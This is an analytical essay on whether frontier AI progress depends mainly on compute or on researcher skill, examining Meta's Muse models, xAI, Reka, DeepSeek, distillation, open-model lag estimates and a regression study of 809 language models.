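Meta's *Introducing Muse Spark* (2026) reports that the company's rebuilt recipe could match Llama 4 Maverick with "over an order of magnitude less compute", an efficiency gain of more than 10 in the terms used for Microsoft's ladder. Meta trained a series of small models, fitted a scaling law to their results, and compared how many training FLOP the recipes needed to reach a given level of performance. The figure therefore depends on a fitted curve and doesn't show that Meta trained a second Maverick with a tenth of the compute.

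A tenfold gain is a big claim, since a tenth of Maverick's final run is about 240,000 GPU-hours, slightly less than Hugging Face used for the final run of SmolLM3, which has only 3 billion parameters. How Meta counted compute may partly explain the gain. Maverick learned partly from Behemoth, and Meta doesn't say whether it included any of Behemoth's compute in Maverick's total. If it did, a tenfold gain would be easier to reach.

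The compute saving concerns pre-training, and Meta attributes it to changes in architecture, optimisation and data curation. The Next Web instead credits "thought compression", in which Meta penalised overlong reasoning during reinforcement learning. Meta describes that method separately, in a part of its announcement about how many tokens the model generates before answering. Shorter reasoning can't explain a saving over Maverick, because Maverick was not a reasoning model. *Life After Llama* correctly describes the gain as a reduction in the processing used for training. The distinction matters because shorter reasoning would not show whether Meta had improved its pre-training know-how.

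A gain of this size doesn't require a great discovery. Dario Amodei put an ordinary improvement at 1.2x, and thirteen of those multiply to 10.7x if they don't interfere with one another. Meta spent nine months on the rebuild, so it would have needed one such improvement every three weeks. That seems achievable for a company that tests changes as systematically as Microsoft does.

But outsiders can't check the number. Meta withheld the model's size, architecture, data and training methods, and its announcement doesn't name the measure of performance. The announcement also omits the compute used to find the new recipe, which matters most for the reduction claim. Meta could have used many times more compute on the experiments behind the recipe than the recipe saves.

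### Why the recipe improved

Meta would have made some of this improvement without hiring anyone, because useful methods were available in published research. DeepSeek had published the recipe for V3 in December 2024, and V3 outranked Llama 4 the following April, so Meta was behind the public state of the art when it began its rebuild. More useful research was published over the next year, including Moonshot AI's work with Muon.

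Meta says its recipe was also "significantly more efficient" than the leading base models available for comparison. If so, public advances can't account for the whole gain. But the comparison is Meta's own, and it leaves out the OpenAI, Anthropic and Google models, whose base versions aren't available to outsiders.

Extra experiments must have helped too, but a shortage of chips doesn't explain the earlier failure well. Microsoft could train the four smallest models on its ladder with about 6 × 10²¹ FLOP. At the speed Denain and Wu assumed for an H800, that is about 6,700 GPU-hours, or four minutes on 100,000 chips. Even the two huge runs that revealed Microsoft's bad data mixture would together have taken less than three days on that many chips. Unless its chips were busy with other work, Meta could have done this kind of testing before Llama 4.

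That leaves the new staff and the new organisation, which arrived together. Meta also changed the order of its work, which is a reason to give the organisation some of the credit. With Llama 4, it was building a model with 2 trillion parameters and using it to train two smaller ones. With Muse Spark, it started with a model it called "small and fast by design" and used it to check the architecture and training methods before building anything larger. The old team could have worked in that order without new recruits, but it may have lacked the authority or thought it unnecessary.

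Meta also used its money to get expert help with data, an advantage separate from chips and training know-how. More than 1,000 physicians helped prepare its health data, and Muse Spark scored 42.8% on HealthBench Hard, a difficult medical test, ahead of GPT-5.4 (40.1%) and Claude Opus 4.6 (14.8%). It trailed on ARC AGI 2, a test of abstract reasoning, scoring 42.5 against about 76 for the best models from Google and OpenAI.

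From the public evidence, I find a simple lack of compute the least convincing explanation for the difference between Llama 4 and Muse Spark. My reading would change if Meta published its experiments.

### From Muse Spark to Muse Wonder

In April 2026, Meta's Muse Spark came fourth on an index that combines Artificial Analysis's tests of AI models, with 52 points, five behind the leaders. By September Meta had released four versions in five months, and the newest, Muse Spark 1.3, came third, behind two Claude models, according to 24/7 Wall St.'s *Meta's Muse Spark 1.3 Scores 62 on Intelligence Index, Sits Third Overall* (2026). This progress is consistent with Hugging Face's advice that teams improve by training often, but the growth in Meta's compute could also explain it.

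Meta released two larger models, Muse Wonder and Muse Wonder Full, in October. It trained them at Prometheus, a data centre that draws about a gigawatt, according to Meta's *Muse Wonder* (2026). Chen (2026) reported in *Meta Muse Wonder Full Ties Claude Sonnet 5.5 on AI* that the Full version scored 56 at launch, level with Claude Sonnet 5.5 and two points behind Claude Opus 5.5.

Two weeks later Meta's position looked worse. Artificial Analysis (2026) rebuilt its index on 27 October, so that tests that were private or had hidden answers made up 60% of it. Claude Opus 5.5 again scored 58. Anthropic and OpenAI now held the first five places, and Google's Gemini 4 Argon came sixth with 50. Muse Wonder Full led one of the nine tests, on knowledge work, but no Meta model was in the top six. Meta's models had not changed in those two weeks. Meta may have prepared them better for the public tests,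 or the new index may give more weight to things they do badly.

In November the ordinary version of Muse Wonder scored 44 on the new index, according to Artificial Analysis' *Meta's Muse Ember is the cheapest model scoring 36* (2026). Anthropic's Claude Fable 5.2, released that month, led with 65, according to Artificial Analysis' *Claude Fable 5.2 (max)*. The 21-point gap overstates how far behind Meta was, because it leaves out Muse Wonder Full. But the ordinary version also scored below Kimi K3.1 Pro, which had 46. Kimi's developer, Moonshot, is one of the Chinese companies with much less compute than the American leaders, although Anthropic has accused it of distilling Claude.

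Eighteen months after Llama 4, Meta was again among the strong developers but had not caught up with the best. This is roughly what the weak form of the reduction claim predicts for a rich company. Defenders of the strong form can explain it only by saying that Meta had not yet finished its experiments, which they could say about any company that is behind.

Meta's comparison of two Muse models gives more support to the view that compute is enough. Meta tested Muse Spark 1.3 and Muse Wonder Full on tasks resembling those it had targeted in post-training and on unfamiliar tasks. Judging by Muse Spark 1.3's results, Muse Wonder Full did better on the unfamiliar tasks than its score on the targeted ones would predict. Meta released both models within about six weeks, so a change of staff is unlikely to explain the difference. A larger training run may have given the newer model broader abilities,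 but Meta has not published the size of either model, and other parts of the training recipe may have changed.

### xAI's rapid rise

xAI had compute almost from the beginning, but it also had unusual people. Musk founded it with 11 others. Igor Babuschkin had worked at DeepMind and OpenAI. Christian Szegedy, from Google, was a co-inventor of batch normalization, a standard way of keeping training stable. Jimmy Ba was a co-inventor of Adam, the optimizer from which AdamW descends. At Microsoft, Greg Yang had developed a method for choosing settings on a small model and transferring them to a large one, which many companies would have counted among their most valuable secrets if Yang and his colleagues had not published it.

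xAI joined the leading AI developers within two years of its founding. Its first model, Grok 1, appeared in November 2023 and was weaker than GPT-4. In 2024 the company built Colossus, a cluster of 100,000 H100s in Memphis, Tennessee, in about four months, and then began to double it. It trained Grok 3 there, and the model reached the top of LMArena's ranking in February 2025. Votes on that site are weak evidence of a model's ability, as Llama 4 showed two months later, but Grok 4 also led Artificial Analysis's index for a while that summer.

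xAI's founders already had their skill in 2023, but the company reached the frontier only after its chips arrived, which favours the compute explanation. Its speed also counts against versions of the skill-barrier view in which an organisation needs many years to develop its own culture. But xAI kept hiring throughout this period and could read everything its rivals published, including DeepSeek's account of how it trained R1. Most importantly, its founders were unusually experienced. Its success shows that experienced people with a huge cluster can catch up quickly, which both sides would expect.

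Epoch AI says in a newsletter that Grok 3 and Grok 4 were "probably also inefficient for their size", and gives them as examples of why the models trained with the most compute aren't always the best. It makes this remark in passing and without a calculation, so the claim deserves only moderate weight. If the claim is right, xAI partly made up for a weaker training recipe by using more compute, and its models' high scores would be poor evidence that it had rebuilt its rivals' know-how.

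It is a little surprising that a team with these founders would have an inefficient recipe. Perhaps Musk cared more about releasing a model quickly than about using compute efficiently, which could have been sensible with so many chips available. Or the founders may have known only part of what a leading company knows, since Yang's method helps with choosing numerical settings but not with choosing data.

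### Departures and rented chips

By February 2026 at least six of Musk's 11 co-founders had left, including all four of the researchers named above. That month Musk's rocket company, SpaceX, bought xAI. No Grok model was among the six highest scorers in the rebuilt index of October 2026, and none led any of the nine tests.

A skill barrier could explain this, but the main alternative is that xAI's rivals simply bought more chips. Epoch AI estimates that xAI, now called SpaceXAI, used the equivalent of 615,000 H100s in December 2025. That was the least of the five American developers it studied, and about 35% of OpenAI's 1.74 million.

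But xAI had a similar relative shortage of chips when it reached the front. Colossus, its main cluster, held about 100,000 H100s in the autumn of 2024, about a quarter of the 386,000 H100 equivalents that OpenAI had in total at the end of that year. OpenAI also used about half of its compute in 2025 to serve its roughly one billion customers. If xAI used a smaller share that way, the gap in research compute was narrower than the gap in total compute. A relative shortage of chips up to the end of 2025 therefore doesn't explain why xAI fell back. It may explain more of what happened in 2026, when OpenAI planned to spend about $50 billion on compute, roughly three times its 2025 budget.

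SpaceX has begun renting some of its computing capacity to other companies, including Anthropic and Google. Owners normally rent out a machine when someone else will pay more for it than they expect to gain by using it themselves. If Anthropic gains more from a chip than SpaceX does because its researchers learn more from each experiment, these rentals support the skill-barrier view.

Anthropic might also want the chips to serve paying customers, in which case its willingness to pay would reflect its sales. SpaceX may have needed the income, or may have built data centres faster than its AI staff could use them. None of these explanations fits the strong form well. A company that thought chips alone would give it the best model would have good reason to keep them, and even more reason not to rent them to its competitors.

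### Separating staff from compute

Measuring what Meta's new staff contributed would require a model they trained with the old amount of compute, or one the old staff trained with the new amount, and Meta produced neither.

| | Staff before the overhaul | Staff after the overhaul |
|---|---|---|
| Compute of early 2025 | Llama 4 | No model |
| Compute of 2026 | No model | Muse Spark and Muse Wonder |

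The empty cells would be a problem even if Meta opened its records. Suppose, with invented numbers, that the old team ran 100 experiments and 5% led to an improvement, while the new team ran 400 and 10% did. Improvements rose by 35, from 5 to 40. If the extra compute had come first, the old team would have found 20 improvements, so compute would seem to account for 15 of the 35. If the new staff had come first, they would have found 10 with the old compute, so the extra compute would seem to account for 30. Compute's apparent share of the increase is 43% in the first case and 86% in the second, though only the order of the changes differs.

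Multiplying avoids this difficulty, because compute raised the number of experiments by a factor of 4 and skill raised the success rate by a factor of 2, which gives eight times as many successes in either order. But an outsider who sees only the eightfold increase can't tell whether it came from this combination or from running eight times as many experiments at the old success rate. Meta hasn't published how many experiments it ran or how many succeeded.

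Comparing more companies doesn't automatically help, because compute and skilled researchers tend to be found at the same companies. The same budget pays for both. Researchers like to work where they can run large experiments, and investors are more willing to fund chips for a company with famous founders. A simple comparison of many companies could therefore find that those with more compute have better models, even if much of the difference came from their staff.

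The founders' departures from xAI are a poor test of how much the company depended on them rather than on its compute. Although the cluster stayed, the founders left one at a time over about two years, while the company hired others and added compute. Some may also have left because the work was already going badly, in which case the company's later scores would be weak evidence of how much it had depended on them.

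## Reka and DeepSeek, skilled teams with less compute

Meta and xAI could afford almost any experiment their researchers proposed, while Reka, a start-up founded in 2022 by researchers from DeepMind and Google Brain, could afford very few. DeepSeek has had to work around American export controls on chips. If skill matters independently of compute, teams like these should build better models than their budgets suggest. Both did, though Reka did so only briefly.

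### Reka's rented clusters

Yi Tay helped lead the design of Google's PaLM 2 language model before leaving in spring 2023 to co-found Reka. A year later, Tay wrote in *Training great LLMs entirely from ground up in the wilderness* that the largest surprise was how unreliable rented chips were. Reka spent months with about 500 A100s, an older Nvidia chip, because its H100s were late. More than 90% of its compute arrived in mid-December 2023. *Reka Core, Flash, and Edge* (Ormazabal, Zheng and colleagues, 2024) reports that the company had about 2,500 H100s and 2,500 A100s at its peak, in up to six clusters.

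New clusters could break down often. One supplier's group of 100 chips had more than 30 machine failures a week at first and about three a week once it stabilized, while another supplier's 300 chips had roughly one every five weeks. A single failed machine stops the whole job, and engineers must restart it from the last checkpoint.

At Google, Tay had once accidentally left a 20-billion-parameter model training for a month, and the run never failed. Google's hardware staff had dealt with such problems so well that its researchers hardly knew about them. Reka's small team had to write its own monitoring tools and install its own file system. Tay could take his knowledge of models to a new company, but not Google's infrastructure or the people who ran it.

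### Gambling on several changes at once

Tay gives 1, 8, 64 and 300 billion parameters as typical sizes for a large company's scaling ladder. By the rule of thumb, training a 64-billion-parameter model on 20 tokens per parameter takes about 5 × 10²³ FLOP. Reka Flash, a 21-billion-parameter model, took about 6 × 10²³ FLOP for its final run of 5 trillion tokens. A single test at 64 billion parameters would therefore have used nearly as much compute as Reka Flash's final run.

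Reka relied instead on YOLO ("you only live once") runs, which change many things at once, based on judgement, without first testing each one. But the team ran a few short ablations on small models and used them to adjust its data mixture by hand.

Jason Wei, an OpenAI researcher who had often worked with Tay, had several times seen a colleague there get a YOLO run to work on the first or second try and produce a leading model. Latent Space's *The 10,000x Yolo Researcher Metagame* reproduces Wei's remarks. Wei normally changes one thing at a time and thinks that a single bad setting can ruin a YOLO run. Wei called the people who succeeded "10-100x AI researchers" and admitted not knowing how they did it.

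Good judgement could save a lot of compute. Suppose, for illustration, that a recipe contains ten uncertain choices and a run works only if all ten are right. A researcher who gets each choice right 70% of the time will succeed in about 3% of runs (0.7¹⁰) and need 35 attempts on average. One who is right 90% of the time will succeed in 35% of runs and need about three attempts. Real choices affect one another and are seldom simply right or wrong, but a moderate advantage on each can still add up to a large one.

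Reka released Flash in February 2024 and a larger model, Reka Core, in April. Core scored 38.2% on a test of graduate-level science questions, level with the original GPT-4 (38.1%) but well behind Claude 3 Opus (50.2%). In May it came seventh on the ranking now called LMArena. Reka had about 20 employees, no more than five of whom worked on pre-training, while Google's Gemini paper had 950 co-authors.

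### Where the judgement came from

Reka's team relied on skill in place of experiments, but they had gained that skill from earlier experiments. Wei's best guess was that the intuition behind YOLO runs takes decades of running experiments to build. Tay said much the same about his own intuition, and he had run many of his experiments on Google's chips.

Reka's use of SwiGLU shows how this helped. SwiGLU, which Noam Shazeer of Google published in 2020, is a small change to the calculations inside each layer of a Transformer. Tay told Latent Space that for a time only Google's papers cited it. Tay and several colleagues had compared many proposed changes to the Transformer and found that most made no difference but SwiGLU did. Outsiders could read Shazeer's paper, but they had little reason to pick SwiGLU out from the other proposals.

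This fits the premise that craft consists of experimental results. But Reka's staff already knew those results, so its success doesn't show that a newcomer could have rediscovered them with 2,500 chips.

YOLO runs are also easy to overrate, because people rarely write up the ones that fail. If 20 start-ups each try one with a 10% chance of success, there is an 88% chance that at least one succeeds, and that success is the one people hear about. Tay wrote that Reka's runs "fortunately turned out well", and Wei counted only successes. Reka did produce three good models within a few months, which makes pure luck less likely, though the models shared much of their recipe and so weren't independent tests.

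Tay went back to Google after a year and a half. *Returning to Google DeepMind* gives mainly personal reasons, including his health and that he preferred research to running a company. Reka discussed a sale to the data company Snowflake, but the talks failed. It then raised $110 million from Snowflake and Nvidia at a valuation of $1 billion, according to SiliconANGLE's *Multimodal AI startup Reka AI raises $110M at $1B valuation* (2025). By then its flagship was Flash, the smaller model. In June 2026 Reka (2026) joined forces with the AI company Moonvalley, and it now describes itself as a laboratory for AI in the physical world, such as robots. It seems to have stopped competing to build the best general-purpose language model.

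Tay has since become more doubtful that outsiders can keep up. Latent Space's *Captaining IMO Gold, Deep Think, On-Policy RL, Feeling the AGI in Singapore* summarises his view that the leading companies' advantage is growing because their researchers keep finding tricks that build on earlier ones. He now works for one of those companies, so he isn't neutral. But his argument would explain why a team could nearly catch the leading companies once, using what it had learned at Google, and then struggle to keep up.

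### What DeepSeek's $5.6 million leaves out

DeepSeek trained its V3 model in 2024 on 2,048 H800s, a version of the H100 that Nvidia made for China. The cluster was about the size of Reka's H100 supply. *DeepSeek-V3 Technical Report* (2024) reports that training took 2.788 million GPU-hours, or $5.576 million at $2 an hour. This total covers only the official training and excludes earlier research and the ablations on architecture, algorithms and data, which would have produced most of the know-how.

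Even the 5,000 GPU-hours that DeepSeek lists for post-training cover only the final version. According to *Olmo 3* (2025), Ai2 tried four learning rates in one stage of post-training its largest Olmo 3 model, each on 256 GPUs for 36 hours. Those four runs took about 37,000 GPU-hours in total.

DeepSeek has not published its total spending on R&D compute. If final runs took the same share of that spending as they did at OpenAI, MiniMax and Z.ai, the total would be between $25 million and $58 million. This estimate is rough at best, because those three companies also paid for other models and DeepSeek may have been more frugal. The estimate also leaves out salaries.

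The official figure is still believable. *LLM Architecture, Scaling Laws, and Economics* (2025) applies ordinary scaling formulas to V3 and predicts about 2.5 million GPU-hours, close to what DeepSeek reported. Meta's Llama 3.1 405B took 30.84 million GPU-hours for similar or worse results, as *Rethinking LLM Advancement* (2025) points out. That is 11 times V3's reported total, but Llama also used 11 times as many parameters for each token (405 billion against 37 billion), which accounts for nearly all of the difference.

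DeepSeek took an existing design, the mixture of experts, and got an unusually sparse version to work well. It also ran its chips efficiently, partly by doing some of the arithmetic at lower precision. By the rule of thumb, V3's pre-training took 3.3 × 10²⁴ FLOP, which implies that the H800s ran at about 35% of their peak speed, at the top of the range that Denain and Wu thought likely. SemiAnalysis gives V3 94.1 points on a combination of four tests, against 95.5 for OpenAI's GPT-4o.

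DeepSeek then turned V3 into the reasoning model R1. Epoch AI estimates that R1 took 4 × 10²⁴ FLOP in total and speculates that OpenAI's o1 took 4 × 10²⁵. The o1 figure assumes that OpenAI started from GPT-4o and used comparatively little compute for post-training, but OpenAI has confirmed neither. If the tenfold difference is real, it is partly because DeepSeek was following o1, which had already shown that the approach worked.

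### DeepSeek's staff and their pay

DeepSeek has only a few hundred employees, many of them graduates of top Chinese universities. Its research team has roughly two levels, Liang Wenfeng and everyone else. 冯 (2026) reports in *DeepSeek无人创业* that the company has no overtime and no formal performance targets. Liang reasons that people can seldom do more than six to eight hours of good work a day, and that tired researchers make bad decisions that waste scarce compute. This implies that judgement is more valuable when chips are scarce.

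DeepSeek's pay is good by Chinese standards but low by American ones. Its junior researchers earn about $100,000 to $200,000 a year, according to Epoch AI, compared with about $350,000 at OpenAI and Anthropic. Even after adjusting for living costs, the American salaries are around twice as high. Most Chinese AI researchers who go to American institutions stay there.

Several of DeepSeek's best-known researchers left for other Chinese companies between November 2025 and April 2026. Luo Fuli now runs Xiaomi's AI laboratory, and Guo Daya helps lead work on agents at ByteDance. Based on the contributor lists on DeepSeek's papers, 冯 thinks few core researchers have left. Departures have become rarer since the company began raising money and granting share options. After two funding rounds, DeepSeek is worth more than 500 billion yuan (about $70 billion).

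In June 2026 DeepSeek wanted to at least double the size of every department, according to Hale's *'Humanity now stands on the eve of AGI'* (2026). TechNode's *DeepSeek reportedly ramps up hiring as it maps out new growth plans* (2026) described a rapid expansion in October. That month the company was raising at least $12 billion, according to Peng's *DeepSeek Raises $12B+, Manus Lands $500M After Its Meta Split* (2026). Liang had told investors in May that compute explained the gap with the United States. DeepSeek's hiring suggests he also expects to need more people, though some of the new staff will work on products.

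Compute is still scarce. From 15 November, users of DeepSeek's website and app ran into limits on how much they could chat. An analysis in the business magazine Caixin, *算力掣肘下 国产AI实验室如何保增长* (杨, 2026), links the compute shortage to slower releases across several Chinese developers.

### Three routes for a company with a tenth of the compute

In April 2026, Epoch AI considered how a company with a tenth of the leaders' compute might keep up. The company could have better ideas, replicate the leaders' ideas, or train on the outputs of their models. Each approach narrows the gap only if it helps the company with less compute more than it helps the leaders. For example, if both double their efficiency, the gap between them is still tenfold.

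Epoch AI thinks that richer companies probably innovate faster than poorer ones, and notes that OpenAI and Google produced modern Transformer-based language models, scaling laws and reasoning models. Richer companies can test more ideas, attract researchers with higher pay, and gain more from improvements that depend on scale. Still, there is some reason to expect better ideas from poorer companies, because a shortage of chips rewards efficiency and a failed gamble wastes less money on a small run. DeepSeek's attention method and its reinforcement-learning method, GRPO, are good examples of such ideas.

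That record is weaker evidence than it looks, because OpenAI and Google also employed many of the best researchers. Their discoveries could have depended as much on their staff as on their chips. Epoch AI itself acknowledges that some of the discoveries may not have needed much compute.

Replication does happen, as when academics came close to matching AlphaFold 2 within seven months, knowing only the outline of its design and using roughly half as much compute. Firms also gain from each other's research. In one estimate that Epoch AI cites, when firms with similar technology spend 10% more on research, a firm's own market value rises by 2 to 3%. Market value is a poor proxy for model quality, but the effect seems too small to offset a tenfold disadvantage.

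Leading companies also benefit from replicating others' methods. For MAI-Thinking-1, Microsoft used both GRPO and DeepSeek's software for moving tokens between chips. When a company publishes its methods, as DeepSeek does, richer rivals can make the same savings.

Distillation gives followers their clearest advantage, and it needs surprisingly little data. DeepSeek distilled R1 into smaller models with about 800,000 examples of around 5,000 tokens each, or 4 billion tokens, compared with 14.8 trillion for V3's pre-training. If MiniMax's alleged exchanges with Claude averaged 10,000 tokens, the company could have collected 100 billion tokens, 25 times as many as DeepSeek used to distil R1.

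How much compute distillation saves depends on the test. For the models distilled from R1, the saving was several-fold on graduate-level science questions and more than a hundredfold on a set of mathematics problems. Broader comparisons show smaller savings. Ai2 trained Olmo 3 on a sixth as many tokens as comparable open models, but distillation was only one part of its method, so Epoch AI treats the factor of six as an upper limit on what distillation saved. OpenAI's smaller models may be another example. GPT-5-mini is probably several times smaller than GPT-5, yet people preferred GPT-5 in only about 56% of comparisons. The mini version does worse, however, on tests of factual recall.

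Epoch AI concludes that these routes narrow a tenfold gap but probably don't close it. Its confidence is limited, and a breakthrough on the scale of reasoning models could overturn this conclusion. The leaders could also make distillation harder by not releasing their best models.

### How far behind the open models are

Most of the strongest Chinese models are open-weight (anyone can download their parameters), so measurements of open models give a rough idea of how followers are doing. *How Far Behind Are Open-Weight Models?* (Raschka, 2026) puts the best of them, Moonshot AI's Kimi K3.1 Pro, 93 days behind the best publicly available closed models on 3 December 2026. Raschka took Kimi's score on an index of many tests and looked up when a closed model had first reached it. R1 was 130 days behind when it came out.

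A three-month lag is compatible with Epoch AI's conclusion, even for a company with far less compute. Anthropic's compute spending grows about fourfold a year. If better methods add a factor of 2.5, the leaders' effective compute (compute multiplied by efficiency) grows tenfold a year, or about 1.8-fold in three months. A company that has a tenth of the leaders' compute and trails by three months would have made up a factor of 10 / 1.8, or about 5.6, through greater efficiency, distillation or both.

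Other measurements give longer lags. Epoch AI finds an average lag of four months since January 2026 on its own index. Mozilla's *The State of Open Source AI* (2026) finds 4.4 months when comparing the length of tasks the models can complete. *How far behind are open models?* uses 17 benchmarks and separates public tests from private ones, though its results may not hold for the newest models. The last column below repeats the calculation for each lag.

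| Measurement | Lag | Factor made up by a company with a tenth of the compute |
|---|---|---|
| Raschka, 3 December 2026 | 93 days | 5.6 |
| Epoch AI, average since January 2026 | 4 months | 4.6 |
| Mozilla, length of tasks | 4.4 months | 4.3 |
| *How far behind are open models?*, public tests | 4 to 6 months | 3.2 to 4.6 |
| *How far behind are open models?*, private tests | 8 to 10 months | 1.5 to 2.2 |

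The estimate depends heavily on the assumed growth rate, and nobody outside Moonshot knows whether the company has a tenth of the leaders' compute. But the public and private test results differ enough to change the conclusion. If the private tests are right, followers have made up only about a factor of two.

Kimi K3.1 Pro's scores support the same conclusion. *Introducing Kimi K3.1 Pro* (Willison, 2026) notes that the model scored 55 on Artificial Analysis's index at launch, two points ahead of Google's Gemini 4 Argon and three behind Claude Opus 5.5. On the rebuilt index, which relies more on private tests, Opus 5.5 kept its score but Kimi fell nine points. Moonshot may have tuned its model too closely to public tests, which is also a known risk of distillation. Raschka adds that the leading companies may have reached Kimi's level earlier with models they kept private, so the true lag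 could be longer.

The best American open model, Amazon's Ergo, was 177 days behind on the same date, nearly twice Moonshot's lag. A lack of chips can't easily explain the difference, because Amazon runs the world's largest cloud business and could have paid for more experiments than Moonshot. Amazon may not, however, have tried to build the strongest model it could.

### How much distillation explains

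American officials and companies attribute much of the Chinese developers' progress to distillation. *国模沉寂两个月，Kimi K3.1 Pro挽尊了吗？* (佘, 2026), a commentary sympathetic to the Chinese side, concedes that the timing looked bad in autumn 2026. Anthropic and others had strengthened their defences against distillation, and for about two months no Chinese developer released a notable flagship model.

Moonshot has replied that the advances in its previous model, Kimi K3, came from original changes to the architecture, including a new optimizer and a more efficient form of attention. 佘 argues that a company could not have obtained these changes through distillation. 佘 also argues that K3.1 Pro's arrival in October, after the defences were in place, disproves the claim that Chinese models depend entirely on distillation.

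佘 is right that a model's answers don't reveal how its layers work, so Moonshot couldn't have learned the architecture from them. But the architecture mainly affects how much a model gains from pre-training, whereas the alleged distillation would mostly have helped with post-training, so Moonshot could have designed its own architecture and also distilled American models. K3.1 Pro's release is also weaker evidence than he suggests, because Moonshot could have collected answers from American models before the defences improved, and a few billion tokens can be enough for distillation.

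Outsiders have tried to settle the matter by looking for words and phrases that particular models overuse. One such analysis suggests that DeepSeek switched from training on OpenAI's outputs to training on Google's. Epoch AI is unsure how much weight to give it, partly because of suggestions that Anthropic's models learned from DeepSeek's. Training the same model with and without the borrowed answers would be a better test, but no accused company has published the results of one.

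The distinction matters more than the scores for rebuilding know-how, because a company that relies on a rival's answers will need the rival's next model to make its own next improvement. Downloading an open model doesn't supply the know-how either. Mozilla checked 16 notable open releases and found that none included the full data recipe. Interconnects' *My bets on open models, mid-2026* (2026) suggests that closed companies may also pull ahead by training directly on feedback from their users, which a follower can't download or distil.

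## A statistical comparison of 809 language models

Reka and DeepSeek built unusually good models on small budgets, but two companies are too few to show how much skill matters in general. In a study dated February 2026, Mertens and colleagues, three researchers at MIT, analyzed the test scores of 809 models released between October 2022 and March 2025. They estimated how much of a model's score comes from compute, how much from methods the whole field shares, and how much from a company's "secret sauce", the private methods that let it get more out of the same compute.

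### The equation

The scores come from MMLU-Pro, a multiple-choice test of academic knowledge and reasoning. Most questions have ten options, so the researchers corrected for lucky guesses. DeepSeek-V3's raw score of 75.9%, for example, became (75.9 − 10) / 90, or 73.2%. They then converted each score into log-odds, the natural logarithm of the ratio of right to wrong answers. A score of 50% has log-odds of 0, 73% has about 1 and 88% has about 2. This conversion accounts for percentage points being harder to gain near the top of the scale.

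They fitted this equation to the data:

log-odds = constant + 0.79 × log₁₀(compute) + period effect + developer effect + model effect

They calculated compute by the usual rule of thumb. The slope of 0.79 means ten times the compute adds 0.79 to the log-odds, enough to raise a model from 50% to 69%. The period effect captures progress that all developers share. There are three periods, each nine months to a year long. The developer effect measures how much better a company's models do than those of small developers with the same compute in the same period. The model effect is what remains after accounting for compute, period and developer.

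A developer effect is easier to understand as a compute factor, the amount by which a small developer would have to multiply its compute to do equally well. Microsoft's effect is 1.41. If M is the factor and C is the compute, then:

0.79 × log₁₀(C) + 1.41 = 0.79 × log₁₀(M × C)

log₁₀(M) = 1.41 / 0.79 ≈ 1.78

M ≈ 10^1.78 ≈ 60

DeepSeek's effect of 0.28 converts to 10^(0.28/0.79), or about 2.3. The table gives the same conversion for all ten major developers. The standard error measures how uncertain each effect is, and an effect smaller than about twice its standard error could easily be zero.

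| Developer | Effect | Standard error | Compute factor |
|---|---|---|---|
| Nvidia | 1.41 | 0.07 | 61 |
| Microsoft | 1.41 | 0.09 | 60 |
| 01.AI | 1.07 | 0.16 | 23 |
| xAI | 0.89 | 0.75 | 13 |
| OpenAI | 0.81 | 0.69 | 10 |
| Anthropic | 0.74 | 0.66 | 9 |
| Alibaba (Qwen) | 0.67 | 0.20 | 7 |
| Google | 0.63 | 0.20 | 6 |
| Meta | 0.54 | 0.28 | 5 |
| DeepSeek | 0.28 | 0.22 | 2.3 |

The factors are less certain than the effects, because the conversion magnifies any error in the slope. Raising the slope by its standard error of 0.19 would make Microsoft's factor about 27, and lowering it by the same amount would make the factor about 225. The data also can't confidently distinguish OpenAI, Anthropic, xAI or DeepSeek from small developers.

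### What accounts for the differences

The researchers used a Shapley decomposition to divide the credit among compute, period and developer. This method adds the factors to the equation in every possible order and averages each factor's contribution. In the invented Meta example, where compute's share of the improvement was 43% or 86% depending on the order, its Shapley share would be 64%.

Across all 809 models, compute accounts for 32% of the variation in scores, developers for 14% and shared progress for about 7%. The remaining 47%, the largest part, is specific to individual models and unexplained by these three factors. Among the 122 models from major developers, compute's share rises to 45% and the unexplained part falls to 36%.

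Unexplained differences in efficiency are large even among one company's models. After adjusting for compute and release period, a model at the 10th percentile of efficiency would need 41 times as much compute to match one at the 90th. On the test, that is roughly the difference between 35% and 65%. Models from the same company would be more alike if each company simply had a good or bad recipe. But much of the spread may not reflect know-how. A company may tune one model for programming and another for general questions, and the first will look inefficient on MMLU-Pro. The sample also includes many fine-tuned versions of the same models. On the leaderboard that supplied most of the scores, 770 entries descend from 211 base models, and the researchers generally assigned each descendant the same compute figure as its base model.

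The effect of shared progress between the first period and the last is 0.69, or a compute factor of 7.5. The midpoints of those periods are about 20 months apart, so the rate is about 3.5 times a year. That is close to the three estimates of roughly 3 to 4 times a year in *The nature of LLM algorithmic progress (v2)*. But the effect for the middle period is 0.70, which would mean the field made no progress between early 2024 and early 2025. It seems more likely that the mix of models on the leaderboard changed.

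Estimates of progress are much higher when they follow only the models that reached each level of ability with the least compute so far. *Catch-Up Algorithmic Progress Might Actually be 60× per Year* (2025), from the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, uses this method and finds gains of 16 to 60 times a year. Mertens and colleagues did a similar analysis of models scoring at least 15%. Among major developers, the compute needed fell 50-fold, from 10^23.1 FLOP for Google's Flan-UL2 to 10^21.4 for Nvidia's Minitron 4B, with shared progress and private methods contributing about equally. With small developers included, it fell about 8,000-fold.

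However, Minitron's compute is misleadingly low. By the rule of thumb, 10^21.4 FLOP trains a 4-billion-parameter model on only about 100 billion tokens. Nvidia needed so few because it had cut Minitron down from a 15-billion-parameter model and then trained it to imitate the larger one. The 50-fold saving leaves out the compute used to train the larger model.

### How firm is the 80–90% at the frontier?

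In the study's best-known result, Mertens and colleagues attribute to compute 77% of the performance of Llama 2 70B, the best model of the first period, and 88% of the performance of GPT-4.5, the best of the last. These percentages depend on where the count of compute starts. The published coefficients reproduce both figures if it starts at about 10¹⁸ FLOP, roughly enough to train a tiny model. Starting at 10²¹ FLOP would give 62% and 84%.

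The rise in score from Llama 2 70B to GPT-4.5 is the better measure because it doesn't depend on a starting point. The score rose from 30.2% to 84.6%, or by 2.5 in log-odds. Compute contributed 2.9, shared progress 0.7 and the developer effect 0.3, while the model effect subtracted 1.3. Compute alone therefore accounts for more than the whole improvement, and by this estimate GPT-4.5 is an inefficient model.

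This calculation needs a figure for GPT-4.5's compute, which OpenAI has not published. The study uses 10^27.6 (about 4 × 10²⁷) FLOP, some 5,000 times Llama 2's compute. For closed models like this one, the researchers relied on estimates by Alan D. Thompson, an independent analyst (not the Thompson who co-wrote the study). His method, described in Thompson (2026), combines prices, chip supplies, private conversations and jumps in benchmark scores, including scores on MMLU-Pro itself. Months before Musk disclosed the size of Grok 3, Thompson had estimated it correctly. But if an analyst infers a model's size partly from its score, a regression will tend to find that size explains the score.

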